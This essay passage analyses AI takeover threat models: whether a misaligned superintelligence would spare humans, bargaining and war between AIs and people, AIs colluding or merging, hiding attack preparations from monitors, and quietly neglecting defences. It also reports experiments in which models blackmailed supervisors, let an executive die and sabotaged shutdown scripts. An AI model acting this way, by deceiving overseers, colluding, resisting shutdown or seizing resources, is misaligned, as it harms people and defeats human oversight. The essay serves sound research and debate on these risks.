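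Yudkowsky and Greenblatt therefore agree that sparing people would take only a small share of the AI's resources, and that an AI with no concern for them wouldn't do it. They disagree about whether the AI would have any concern. If it had none, it wouldn't spare people even if doing so took a thousandth of the resources. If it were willing to use a millionth of its resources on them, they could survive even if saving them took a hundred times more than Greenblatt estimated.

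The outcome also depends on how the AI's concern for people grows with its resources. Greenblatt measures concern as a share of resources. An AI that set aside a millionth of its resources for people could always cover the loss from a month's delay, much as someone who gives away 1 per cent of their income can give more after a pay rise.

An AI might instead put a fixed value on each life. In an example from a reader of Greenblatt's notes, the AI loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using 8 million stars, so it would readily give up the solar system to avoid killing them. That reader thinks such an AI would slow its expansion and let people live.

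That may be too hopeful. By one common estimate, the reachable universe contains around 20 billion galaxies, so one part in 120 billion of it is a sixth of a galaxy, or more than 10 billion stars if the galaxy is like ours. The AI in the example would kill everyone to avoid a month's delay, even though it cares about each person and the delay would lose it only a minute fraction of what it could have. Greenblatt's argument is much stronger for an AI that thinks of what it gives up as a share of the total, as people often do when they give to charity.

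### Paying for survival

People might try to buy the sunlight they need. The economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky objects that the theory assumes both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Trade would give the AI no reason to leave people a field if it could get more by covering the field with solar panels than by letting people live off it and buying what they made.

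*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. People can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave the AI nothing worth stealing. A patient AI then does better by paying in advance for the goods it would otherwise have stolen. Even when the AI steals, it can gain by leaving people some of what they make. People do worse as the model removes their ability to punish the AI and to leave.

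This could matter while the AI still depends on human work, but an AI in full control of a robot economy could make nearly anything people make, and more cheaply. In *AI 2027*, only a few niche industries still sell goods, such as scrap from old equipment, to the robot economy by late 2029. Threatening to stop work wouldn't save people if their land was worth more to the AI than their work.

### Where a little concern might come from

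Training might lead an AI to care about people. Christiano argues that preferences form messily, and that a mind could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it in many ways. Humans are the only intelligent species we know of, and many of them care a little about weaker creatures, although evolution was not directed at producing that care. He finds a 50 per cent chance that an AI would care this much plausible, but thinks 10 per cent is too low.

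Soares thinks that getting a very capable AI to care even a tiny bit about people, after it has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something similar to people, but he expects it to build an improved version of that thing, and the people who already exist would still die.

*AI 2027* ends with office creatures that satisfy Agent-4's liking for approval better than people would. So for people to survive, an AI needs more than some trace of humanity in its goals. It has to care about what happens to existing people, or at least be reluctant to interfere with them. One commenter on Soares's post thinks an AI might well learn this reluctance from human culture. Such an AI would have no urge to create people if there were none, but it would leave existing people alone.

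AI 2027 says Agent-4 might care about human well-being, and that concern would cover people who are already alive. It also accepts that the AI could get its raw material from elsewhere in the solar system. An AI only slightly different from the one it depicts might therefore have left the cities standing and built around them.

The AI could also have a reason to spare people if someone else cared about them. It might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans or for stored copies of their minds. Soares finds the sale of stored minds plausible, but the AI would first scan people and destroy their bodies, which most people would see as being killed.

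A stranger suggestion is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each expects the other to reason in the same way. Suppose some civilisations elsewhere kept control of their AIs. They could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that spare their makers. An AI that had just taken over couldn't be certain it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it put the chance at one in a million, and the reward was worth 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, sparing people would be worth a hundred-millionth of its resources, ten times Greenblatt's upper estimate of the share needed.

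The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are invented, and nobody knows how to find better ones. The AI would have to take this sort of reasoning seriously, and somebody elsewhere would have to prefer saving humans to anything else they could trade for. Greenblatt thinks some such beings probably exist, but says it isn't obvious that an AI would care about these trades. The reader who proposed the example with the stars gives a 1 per cent chance to training producing enough concern, 1 per cent to trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5–10 per cent to trade with aliens. The reader thinks kind aliens wouldn't be enough, because they would have to care about the loss of humans in particular and not feel that a trillion happy beings elsewhere made up for it.

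### What could defeat it

An impatient AI might care about people and still refuse to wait. If it valued results 10 per cent less for each year of delay, it would lose almost 1 per cent of everything it wanted by waiting a month, nearly nine million times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt starts to worry when the AI would lose much more than a millionth from a month's delay. To keep the loss to a millionth, the AI would have to discount results by only about a thousandth of 1 per cent a year, which is far more patient than most people are. He adds that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, since it would care less about the distant rewards and be more willing to accept a deal.

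Competition could make even a short delay a serious disadvantage. If two AIs each had an economy that doubled every year, and one paused for a month to protect people, its rival's economy would end up about 6 per cent larger. If their economies doubled every six weeks, the rival's would end up about 65 per cent larger. The pause would make almost no difference to the total resources the two AIs could eventually reach, but it might decide which of them got those resources. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubts that such conflicts would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

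An AI could also simply never get around to saving people. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of very cheap, very minor things unrelated to their main work. Arnault could buy about 2 billion different things at $77 each, but far more than 2 billion things are for sale, so he probably won't buy any particular one. An AI managing a whole planet's industry might find small priorities easier to handle, and Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is possible but unlikely.

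Indifference or neglect is the remaining explanation for the killing in *AI 2027*. The AIs wait more than two years to make their position safe, so impatience doesn't explain it, and Consensus-1 has no rival, so competition doesn't either.

An AI that didn't want to expand would avoid the conflict over land. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. He also warns that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build an energetic one to do its work. The first reply no longer applies once an AI has taken over, because its makers can't build anything without its permission. But an AI content with one solar panel would have had little reason to take over.

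Other slight preferences could make things worse for people, such as a dislike of them or a particular wish to turn the Earth into a datacentre. Christiano points out that the AI would gain so few resources by killing people that a tiny preference either way would outweigh them. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people or alter them drastically, though training might produce such a wish because people feature so heavily in it. An AI might also kill or mistreat people to carry out a threat against somebody who cared about them.

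### Greenblatt's sum

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from trade. If it did, he puts the chance that impatience, competition or neglect would override that motive at 20 per cent. Together, these estimates give a roughly 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and is enough to keep people alive.

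He then adjusts his estimate in people's favour for two reasons. He gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. He also sees some chance that it wouldn't want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

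His estimate of extinction, given that misaligned AIs have taken over, combines this with two other causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total, rounded | 25% |

Expected fatalities are higher than 25 per cent because many people could die even if not everyone does. In the 75 per cent of cases in which humanity survives, Greenblatt guesses that about 35 per cent of people die on average, many of them in the fight for power. That adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26 percentage points, for a total of around 50 per cent.

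Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and his result depends mostly on his initial estimate of an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least slight concern for people. If that chance were 12 per cent, in line with the sceptical reader's estimates, the chance that the concern existed and was enough to protect people would be only about 10 per cent. That would leave about a 90 per cent chance that nothing protected them from the expansion. In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33 per cent likely. He later revised those estimates downwards.

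Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to care about people even slightly. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". Soares says he hasn't thought much about the alternatives, because he cares mainly about who controls the rest of the universe, and people would lose control of it even if the AI spared them.

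Christiano's earlier estimate was close to Greenblatt's. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of causing billions of deaths, rather than a 99 per cent chance. They differ about the cause. Greenblatt attributes more than half of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. Christiano thinks an indifferent AI could incidentally kill people for resources, which is the case closest to the ending of *AI 2027*, but he considers this less likely than deaths from conflict between AIs, from a weak AI's struggle to take over, or from an AI with some other preference that people get in the way of.

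### Whether half of humanity could die

The researcher John Clark Levin admires Greenblatt's work but thinks a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He compares it to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. Similarly, he thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

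Levin gives two main reasons. The first is that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or decide to exterminate them. The second is that societies tend to protect their members fairly well until their defences collapse, and then deaths rise very quickly. An army can shield civilians from massacre until it loses, and hospitals can keep deaths in a pandemic low until they run out of beds.

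He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence leads to extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

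Greenblatt's figure of 50 per cent for expected fatalities is an average over possible outcomes, so it doesn't mean he expects half of humanity to die. An even chance of everybody or nobody dying would give the same figure. But he does give a 10 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people without killing everyone. Levin's objection is strongest against this scenario, because Greenblatt doesn't explain how the others survive.

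His point about resistance is stronger for the period before a takeover is complete. Once an AI has effectively all the power, desperate people may no longer threaten it enough to give it a reason to kill them all. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the trade-offs as carefully as Greenblatt's argument assumes. When today's AI models defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might kill people even if doing so badly hurt its own interests.

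An AI in full control could choose how many people to keep alive. If it wanted some to study, or to sell to aliens, a few thousand might be enough. Levin groups that outcome with extinction, while Greenblatt would count it as survival.

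## Whether rival AIs would combine and whether people could resist

An AI that already has all the power can choose what happens to people. Before it gains that power, people are opponents who own the datacentres, command the armies and can switch machines off. An AI that wants what they have must fight them, deceive them or make a deal with them.

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two opponents would both be better off if they agreed in advance on roughly what a war would have decided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments so often fail to reach such agreements. Other researchers have since applied his answer to AI.

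### The range of possible deals

Suppose an AI and humanity dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's energy and computers. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. The AI can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and people can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

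If the AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the AI would lose *a* and people would lose *h* by fighting, both sides prefer a deal to war when the AI's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h*. Such a deal always exists if war causes losses, the two sides agree about the odds, they can divide the prize, and neither likes to gamble. An AI might prefer to gamble if it had little use for half the world but a great deal of use for all of it.

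Fearon gives two main reasons why opponents miss such deals. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't convincingly reveal. Before their war of 1904–5, Japan knew better than Russia how well the Japanese army would fight. Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it. Russia therefore refused to compromise with an opponent it thought was weak.

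In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between people and AIs, because nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war to learn from. If the AI in the example puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and people put it at 0.5, the AI will want at least 0.7 of the prize and people will offer at most 0.6. People who think of AIs as obedient tools may not even consider bargaining with them.

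The other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. This can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

### An opponent that keeps getting stronger

Suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning a war will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.95. The AI will then expect 0.85 from a war, so people will be able to keep at most 0.15. Fighting now is worth 0.3 to them. Both sides would be better off if the AI promised to leave people 0.3 for good, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

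The AI could try to make up for this by letting people have everything in the meantime. If that period is worth a tenth of the prize's value, people get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.24, which is still less than they expect from fighting. If it is worth a fifth, they get 0.32 and should accept. So a sudden rise in the AI's power is more dangerous than one a long way off. Goldstein worries about a sudden rise because AI models sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and because AIs that improve AIs could speed up the process.

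The AI can also work out that people have reason to attack while they still can, which gives it a reason to attack first, and people know that too. Fearon adds that the side losing power may fight even if it doesn't expect a later attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. For people, that peace could mean permanent disempowerment.

A first-strike advantage makes this worse. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if people strike first. The AI now needs at least 0.65 of the prize to accept peace, and people need at least 0.45. These shares add up to more than 1, so no split can satisfy both sides.

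Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that present law pushes people and AIs into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by trying to defeat the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. A company owns its AI and will want to replace one that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI has reason to resist because it can't pursue its own goals once it is replaced, and its resistance gives the company and the government more reason to shut it down.

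Their conclusion applies to an AI with a real chance of winning. A weak AI that resisted would usually lose, so it might do better to cooperate, or pretend to cooperate.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gets through the dangerous period by deceiving people. In early 2028 people could still switch off this rising power, and on this theory they should. They don't because they don't know it is their opponent. In the story, hidden information prevents the only war people might have won, although it often causes wars between states.

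### What would make a deal hold

People and AIs can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other because, as Salib and Goldstein observe, nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Threatening to punish a disobedient AI doesn't help much if it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down would appeal to it more, but people could take that right away whenever they felt threatened.

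Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies can. An AI might give people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and both parties gain from it. After many such bargains, each side would have a lot to lose from a war.

But repetition alone doesn't solve the gunslingers' problem, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Trade has to make the other side worth more alive than what its killer could take. An AI with a 0.95 chance of victory expects 0.85 from war. If trade doubled the value of the prize, an equal split would give the AI 1, so it should keep the peace. If trade added only 5 per cent, its half would be 0.525, and it should attack.

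This could work while AIs still depend on human labour, factories and goodwill. Salib and Goldstein think that period could last longer than many people expect, since it may still be worth employing people for some tasks even after AIs are better at every task. But their proposal covers only moderately powerful AIs, and an AI with its own robot economy would gain very little from human work.

Another approach is to stop the balance of power from shifting. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give up some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. Goldstein suggests limits on how fast AIs improve, better ways to measure what they can do, and a role for them in democratic politics. He also considers giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a clear border to respect.

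A limit on AI capabilities deals with the problem most directly, since people have much less reason to attack if the AI's chance never reaches 0.95. But somebody would have to enforce the limit, including against companies and governments that would gain by breaking it. An AI may also refuse an off switch, even when the rest of the deal is good, because accepting one would weaken it in every later negotiation.

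These arrangements would do little to restrain an AI vastly stronger than people. The largest share of the prize that people can hold is 1 − *p* + *a*, where *p* is the AI's chance of winning a war and *a* is the share of the prize it would lose by fighting. If *p* is 0.999 and *a* is 0.0001, people can hold about a thousandth of the prize. Goldstein accepts that the model is not useful for understanding people who step on anthills. Whether such an AI spared people who posed no threat would depend on what it valued.

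### Why two AIs might build a third

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart would both lose something in a war, so both would do better by agreeing to divide the world. But the Chinese AI is behind. If the gap is growing, it has the same reason as people to distrust a treaty, since Agent-5 may later be strong enough to break it.

A jointly built successor like Consensus-1 could solve this problem by enforcing the agreement itself, so neither AI would have to rely on the other keeping its word. Once Consensus-1 controls both sides' computers and weapons, neither AI has the means to fight, so it no longer matters which would have won a war.

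Replacing the old systems gradually also makes sense in theory. Fearon finds that when land makes its owner stronger, so that one concession can lead to demands for more, disputes over it cause war only if even the smallest possible transfer would abruptly change the odds of winning. The two sides can avoid war if they can trade small pieces and keep the balance roughly level. Computers are easier to hand over in small pieces than land such as a mountain range.

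AIs might also be able to check each other in ways that governments can't. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* says they could plausibly establish trust by inspecting each other's code, but that they wouldn't need to do this to combine against people. History offers some support for the idea that rivals can combine without trust. European governments that deeply distrusted one another still divided most of Africa between them. When they later fought each other in the First World War, it did little to help the people whose land they had taken.

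Code inspection would be much harder with today's models, because their code mostly describes how to run a huge network of numbers, and any goals they have are somewhere in those numbers. The AIs in the story have to learn to read and write goals in such networks before they can merge, because otherwise each would be handing its weapons to a successor neither understood.

### What could prevent the merger

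Either AI might secretly keep a datacentre or a stock of weapons. Each would want to know that the other had no such reserve, but a reserve is useful because the other side doesn't know about it. Consensus-1 could search for reserves after it took over, but until then each AI would have to estimate what the other was hiding. If each suspected that the other was stronger than it looked, both might keep reserves and never complete the exchange.

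A flaw in the successor's design could be even harder to find. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), argues that people could never make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because any tools it gave them for checking its compliance would contain a fault they couldn't detect. Similarly, if one AI were much stronger than the other, it could design a successor that appeared to serve both but served only its designer.

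A two-month lead may be large in *AI 2027*, because each copy of Agent-4 does about eight years' worth of research in that time. DeepCent's AI would have good reason to be unsure what its rival had learned. The merger is more plausible if the Chinese AI has nearly caught up, or if its rival can no longer improve much.

A much stronger AI also has less need to share. If it would beat its rival with probability 0.95, and fighting would bring losses equal to 0.1 of the prize, then fighting is worth 0.85 of the prize to it, and the rival can get at most 0.15. The weaker AI could demand more by threatening to tell people what the stronger one was planning. But people might not believe the warning, and they might start asking what the weaker AI had been planning itself.

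Goals can also be incompatible, but less often than it might seem. Two AIs that want the Earth for different purposes can divide it, take turns, or give one of them the Earth and the other a larger share of space. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are really problems of commitment. For example, two sides could avoid a war by drawing lots for the prize, if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

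A deal is harder to reach if each AI cares about what the other does with its share. Suppose one wants as many copies of something as possible and the other wants as few as possible. The second AI would then benefit if a war destroyed resources, and there might be no deal that both preferred to fighting. But AIs with similar training seem unlikely to want exact opposites. Another commenter, abramdemski, observes that companies train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and that an AI trained on another's output can come to act like it. Several companies might therefore produce AIs with much the same goals and little to fight about.

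Cooperation between misaligned AIs is therefore quite plausible if they are close in strength and both expect to gain more from taking power than from serving people. A complete merger is a much more specific prediction, and people could lose control without one. Two AIs could cooperate just by keeping quiet about each other until people could no longer interfere.

### Whether an AI would side with people

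The AIs might also make deals with people. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could transform industry, asked in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post why misaligned AIs would ally only with each other. A single defector could expose the rest. People could offer the defector property under laws they were already committed to upholding, whereas an AI plotting a coup is by definition planning to break the law and deceive its partners. For much the same reason, revolutionaries have often turned on each other after winning.

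The researcher Lukas Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks people are unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, and an AI seeking resources might not accept less. He also thinks that once AIs reached some level of ability, people would be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others.

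Davidson answers that an easily satisfied AI may prefer a small but secure payment to a risky coup. People would be attractive partners for such an AI, but not for one that wants to control other star systems.

People could prepare for this by deciding what they can offer and making the offer legally binding before they need it. A confession would be valuable even from an AI that was itself misaligned, provided people could check the evidence. Checking it would be easier while the AIs were only somewhat smarter than people.

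### RAND's three routes to extinction

If the deals fail, an AI that wants to be rid of people still has to kill them. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works on national security, examined how AI could contribute to human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. The study is an analysis of scenarios, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the exercises wargames.

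RAND concluded that AI was unlikely, at the time, to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still do enormous damage if somebody programmed it to, connected it to critical systems and let it make the decisions. An actor would have to intend extinction and, The Sociable reports, hide its actions from human observers.

According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Michael Vermeer, the study's first-listed author, thinks nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to kill everyone and considers pandemics a bigger threat. He wants AI research to continue with stronger safety measures. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he argues that a little mathematics shows human extinction is harder to cause than many people suppose.

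According to the study, an AI that had to rely on existing infrastructure would need people to run power stations and make chips, so it would probably destroy itself by killing them. It would also have no way to reach survivors on remote islands. Consensus-1 has neither problem in 2030, since it has its own robot economy and drones.

If industry spread far enough to overheat the planet, everyone could also die without anyone intending it. RAND's finding about intent is most convincing for the next few years, before any AI controls enough industry to change the planet by accident.

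### Preparing an attack unseen

Kaveh, the physicist who doubts that machines could cover the Earth so quickly, also doubts that an AI could secretly prepare a worldwide attack. It would have to put equipment in the right places in many countries, and somebody could come across any part of it. If the preparations involve 1,000 steps, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret is only about 37 per cent.

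The risk of discovery is a serious obstacle for an AI working in secret from a few stolen computers, but much less so for one that openly runs the laboratories, the warehouses and the systems that monitor for suspicious activity. Its preparations would resemble its ordinary work, and many of the inspectors would be copies of itself. If each step had a one in 100,000 chance of discovery, a plot of about 1,000 steps would have a 99 per cent chance of staying secret.

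Kaveh's objection makes an early attack unlikely and gives an AI another reason to wait. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the AI kills people after they have handed over control of nearly everything. Even there, the plan works only if no government has kept an independent way to see what is happening.

### Defenders would have new technology too

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* makes killing people look far too easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the leading AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

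Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of about 18. Each person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so such defences could stop even measles from spreading. An attacker would look for something these defences didn't stop, but continuous monitoring would make it harder to infect the world without being noticed.

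These defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must control physical security in at least some places, and Consensus-1 must not control all of those authorities. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every defence at once. Finally, it must not have so much influence over what people read and hear that nobody bothers to build defences.

Buterin is more hopeful about defending against hacking than most security experts. If good bug-finding AIs are available to everyone, he argues, programmers can use them to remove flaws before releasing software. *AI 2027* describes 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin says that if they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, they would be much less powerful than the story suggests. To protect against persuasion by AI, he proposes that people have their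 own AIs, only slightly weaker than the persuader, to warn them about manipulation.

An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so defences might deter it even if they only had a good chance of making its attack partly fail. This is a strong point against the ending of *AI 2027*, because Consensus-1 has so little to gain. If killing people would increase the value of its future by one part in a million, it shouldn't accept even a one in 100,000 chance of losing everything. So even defences that would almost certainly fail could save people, as long as the AI wasn't sure of that failure.

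### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo replied that the defenders in the race ending would have nobody to build their defences. By 2028 in that scenario, the leading companies and their AIs have absorbed, befriended or crushed their competitors. The AIs that could design filters, loyal advisers and secure software are planning the takeover themselves or descend from AIs that are. They could make the crucial projects fail.

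Davidson wondered whether AIs could hold back ideas for defences without being detected. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts found a very good idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI could get away with neglecting the defences that would stop it. It could publicly fund many other impressive defences, and people would disagree about whether the neglected ones mattered. He compares this to a company that says it supports limits on its own power but never gets round to the most effective ones. He thinks some people would be suspicious, but too few to act.

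Davidson's test could work well early on, when human experts can still recognise a good defence, but it would be much weaker against an AI whose best ideas no human could have thought of. Finnveden points out that a company united in its distrust of its AIs would have far more influence over them than a few worried employees. In the story, the managers trust Agent-5 and worry mostly about China.

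An independent AI would be a better safeguard, but Kokotajlo thinks it would have to be trustworthy and nearly as capable as the leading AI. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of each other during the period of fastest progress. Even then, he expects making its AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months.

Davidson considers a six-month lag acceptable, since an AI that needs years to build its factories can't turn a short lead in software into an immediate victory. This argument gets stronger the more slowly industry grows. If the robot economy takes a year or more to double, a loyal AI that arrives six months late could still be in time to help people protect themselves.

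A country that survived the attack might still lose. Kokotajlo gives the example of a France whose power grid and computer networks could resist a superintelligent hacker, but which would still have to face an army of robots and drones from the American and Chinese economies. Buterin's defences could turn a massacre that takes hours into a long war, but France would probably lose that war unless it had allies with comparable industry.

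Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be a lot less "clean" than the ones he described, and might look more like a messy war than a single decisive attack. He and his co-authors kept the ending simple partly to save words. He agrees with Buterin that slower progress would leave more time for defence, and that relying on one dominant AI and hoping it was loyal would be dangerous. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether anyone else would still have a capable AI they could trust when they needed it.

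## What experiments on AI models show about these motives

Researchers can put today's AI models in small invented situations and see whether they harm someone who is in the way, refuse to be switched off, take resources that belong to others, or side with other AIs against people. These experiments are an indirect form of evidence, since nobody can give a superintelligence the world's factories and observe how it treats the people living nearby.

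These models are far weaker than Consensus-1, and most of the tests are short. The tests can still show whether the motives that theory predicts appear at all, and what triggers them.

### A person in the way

The closest test so far to the killing in *AI 2027* comes from a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study placed models in fictional companies where they could act on their own. In the best-known case, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

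Most other companies' models did much the same. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* gives a much lower rate, 12 per cent, for Meta's Llama 4.

In a harsher version, an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The automatic call for help had to pass through the AI, which, as Lawfare explains, could cancel alerts it thought unimportant. The company intended this power for drills. VentureBeat reports that most of the models cancelled the alert and let the executive die, which also prevented their own replacement. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reports that instructions not to endanger people or leak secrets made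 misbehaviour in the study less common but didn't end it.

Anthropic called the server-room setup "extremely contrived", but the experiment does show that many 2025 models would let a person die for a goal, at least in a fictional office scenario. However, the executive was a threat to the AI, and his death removed that threat. People are no threat to Consensus-1 by 2030, and a model that would kill to avoid being replaced might still not kill people for being a minor inconvenience.

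### Why Claude turned to blackmail

By 2026, newer models mostly refused these particular temptations. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage on models from several companies. The models clearly refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, a length limit cut off some answers, but all of those were heading toward a refusal. But both scenarios were famous by then, and *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public ones.

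In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier models' behavior mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. When it was given an email account and faced a dilemma, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

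They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they gave the AI in a related scenario a name other than Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more, perhaps because the new name made it act less like the character Anthropic had trained. They also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on invented stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

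Critics have long suspected that models in these tests are only playing a role they learned from fiction, and this evidence largely supports them. A model playing a villain can still do harm, since it would send actual threats if it had a working email account. The role-play explanation matters more for predicting what later models will do. If models misbehave because they fall back on a fictional character, developers can train them to have a better one. An AI that had worked out for itself that people were obstacles would be harder to fix, because its reasoning wouldn't depend on fiction.

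The training experiments also show that a model can score well on a test and still misbehave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on examples of an AI refusing temptations similar to those in the test, which only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the AI advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of examples resembling the test that was 28 times as large, and seemed to improve behaviour more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on examples resembling the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than some later Claude models.

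### Refusing to stop

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a job. It gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted by interfering with the script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

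An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent of runs for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4 resisted in 2 per cent of runs even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Thorstad objects that this was a single study of a single task, that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

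A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing that. These models seem to have been trying to finish the maths. Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown for the sake of its task, but it would resist regardless of instructions, while most of these models complied when the instruction was clear.

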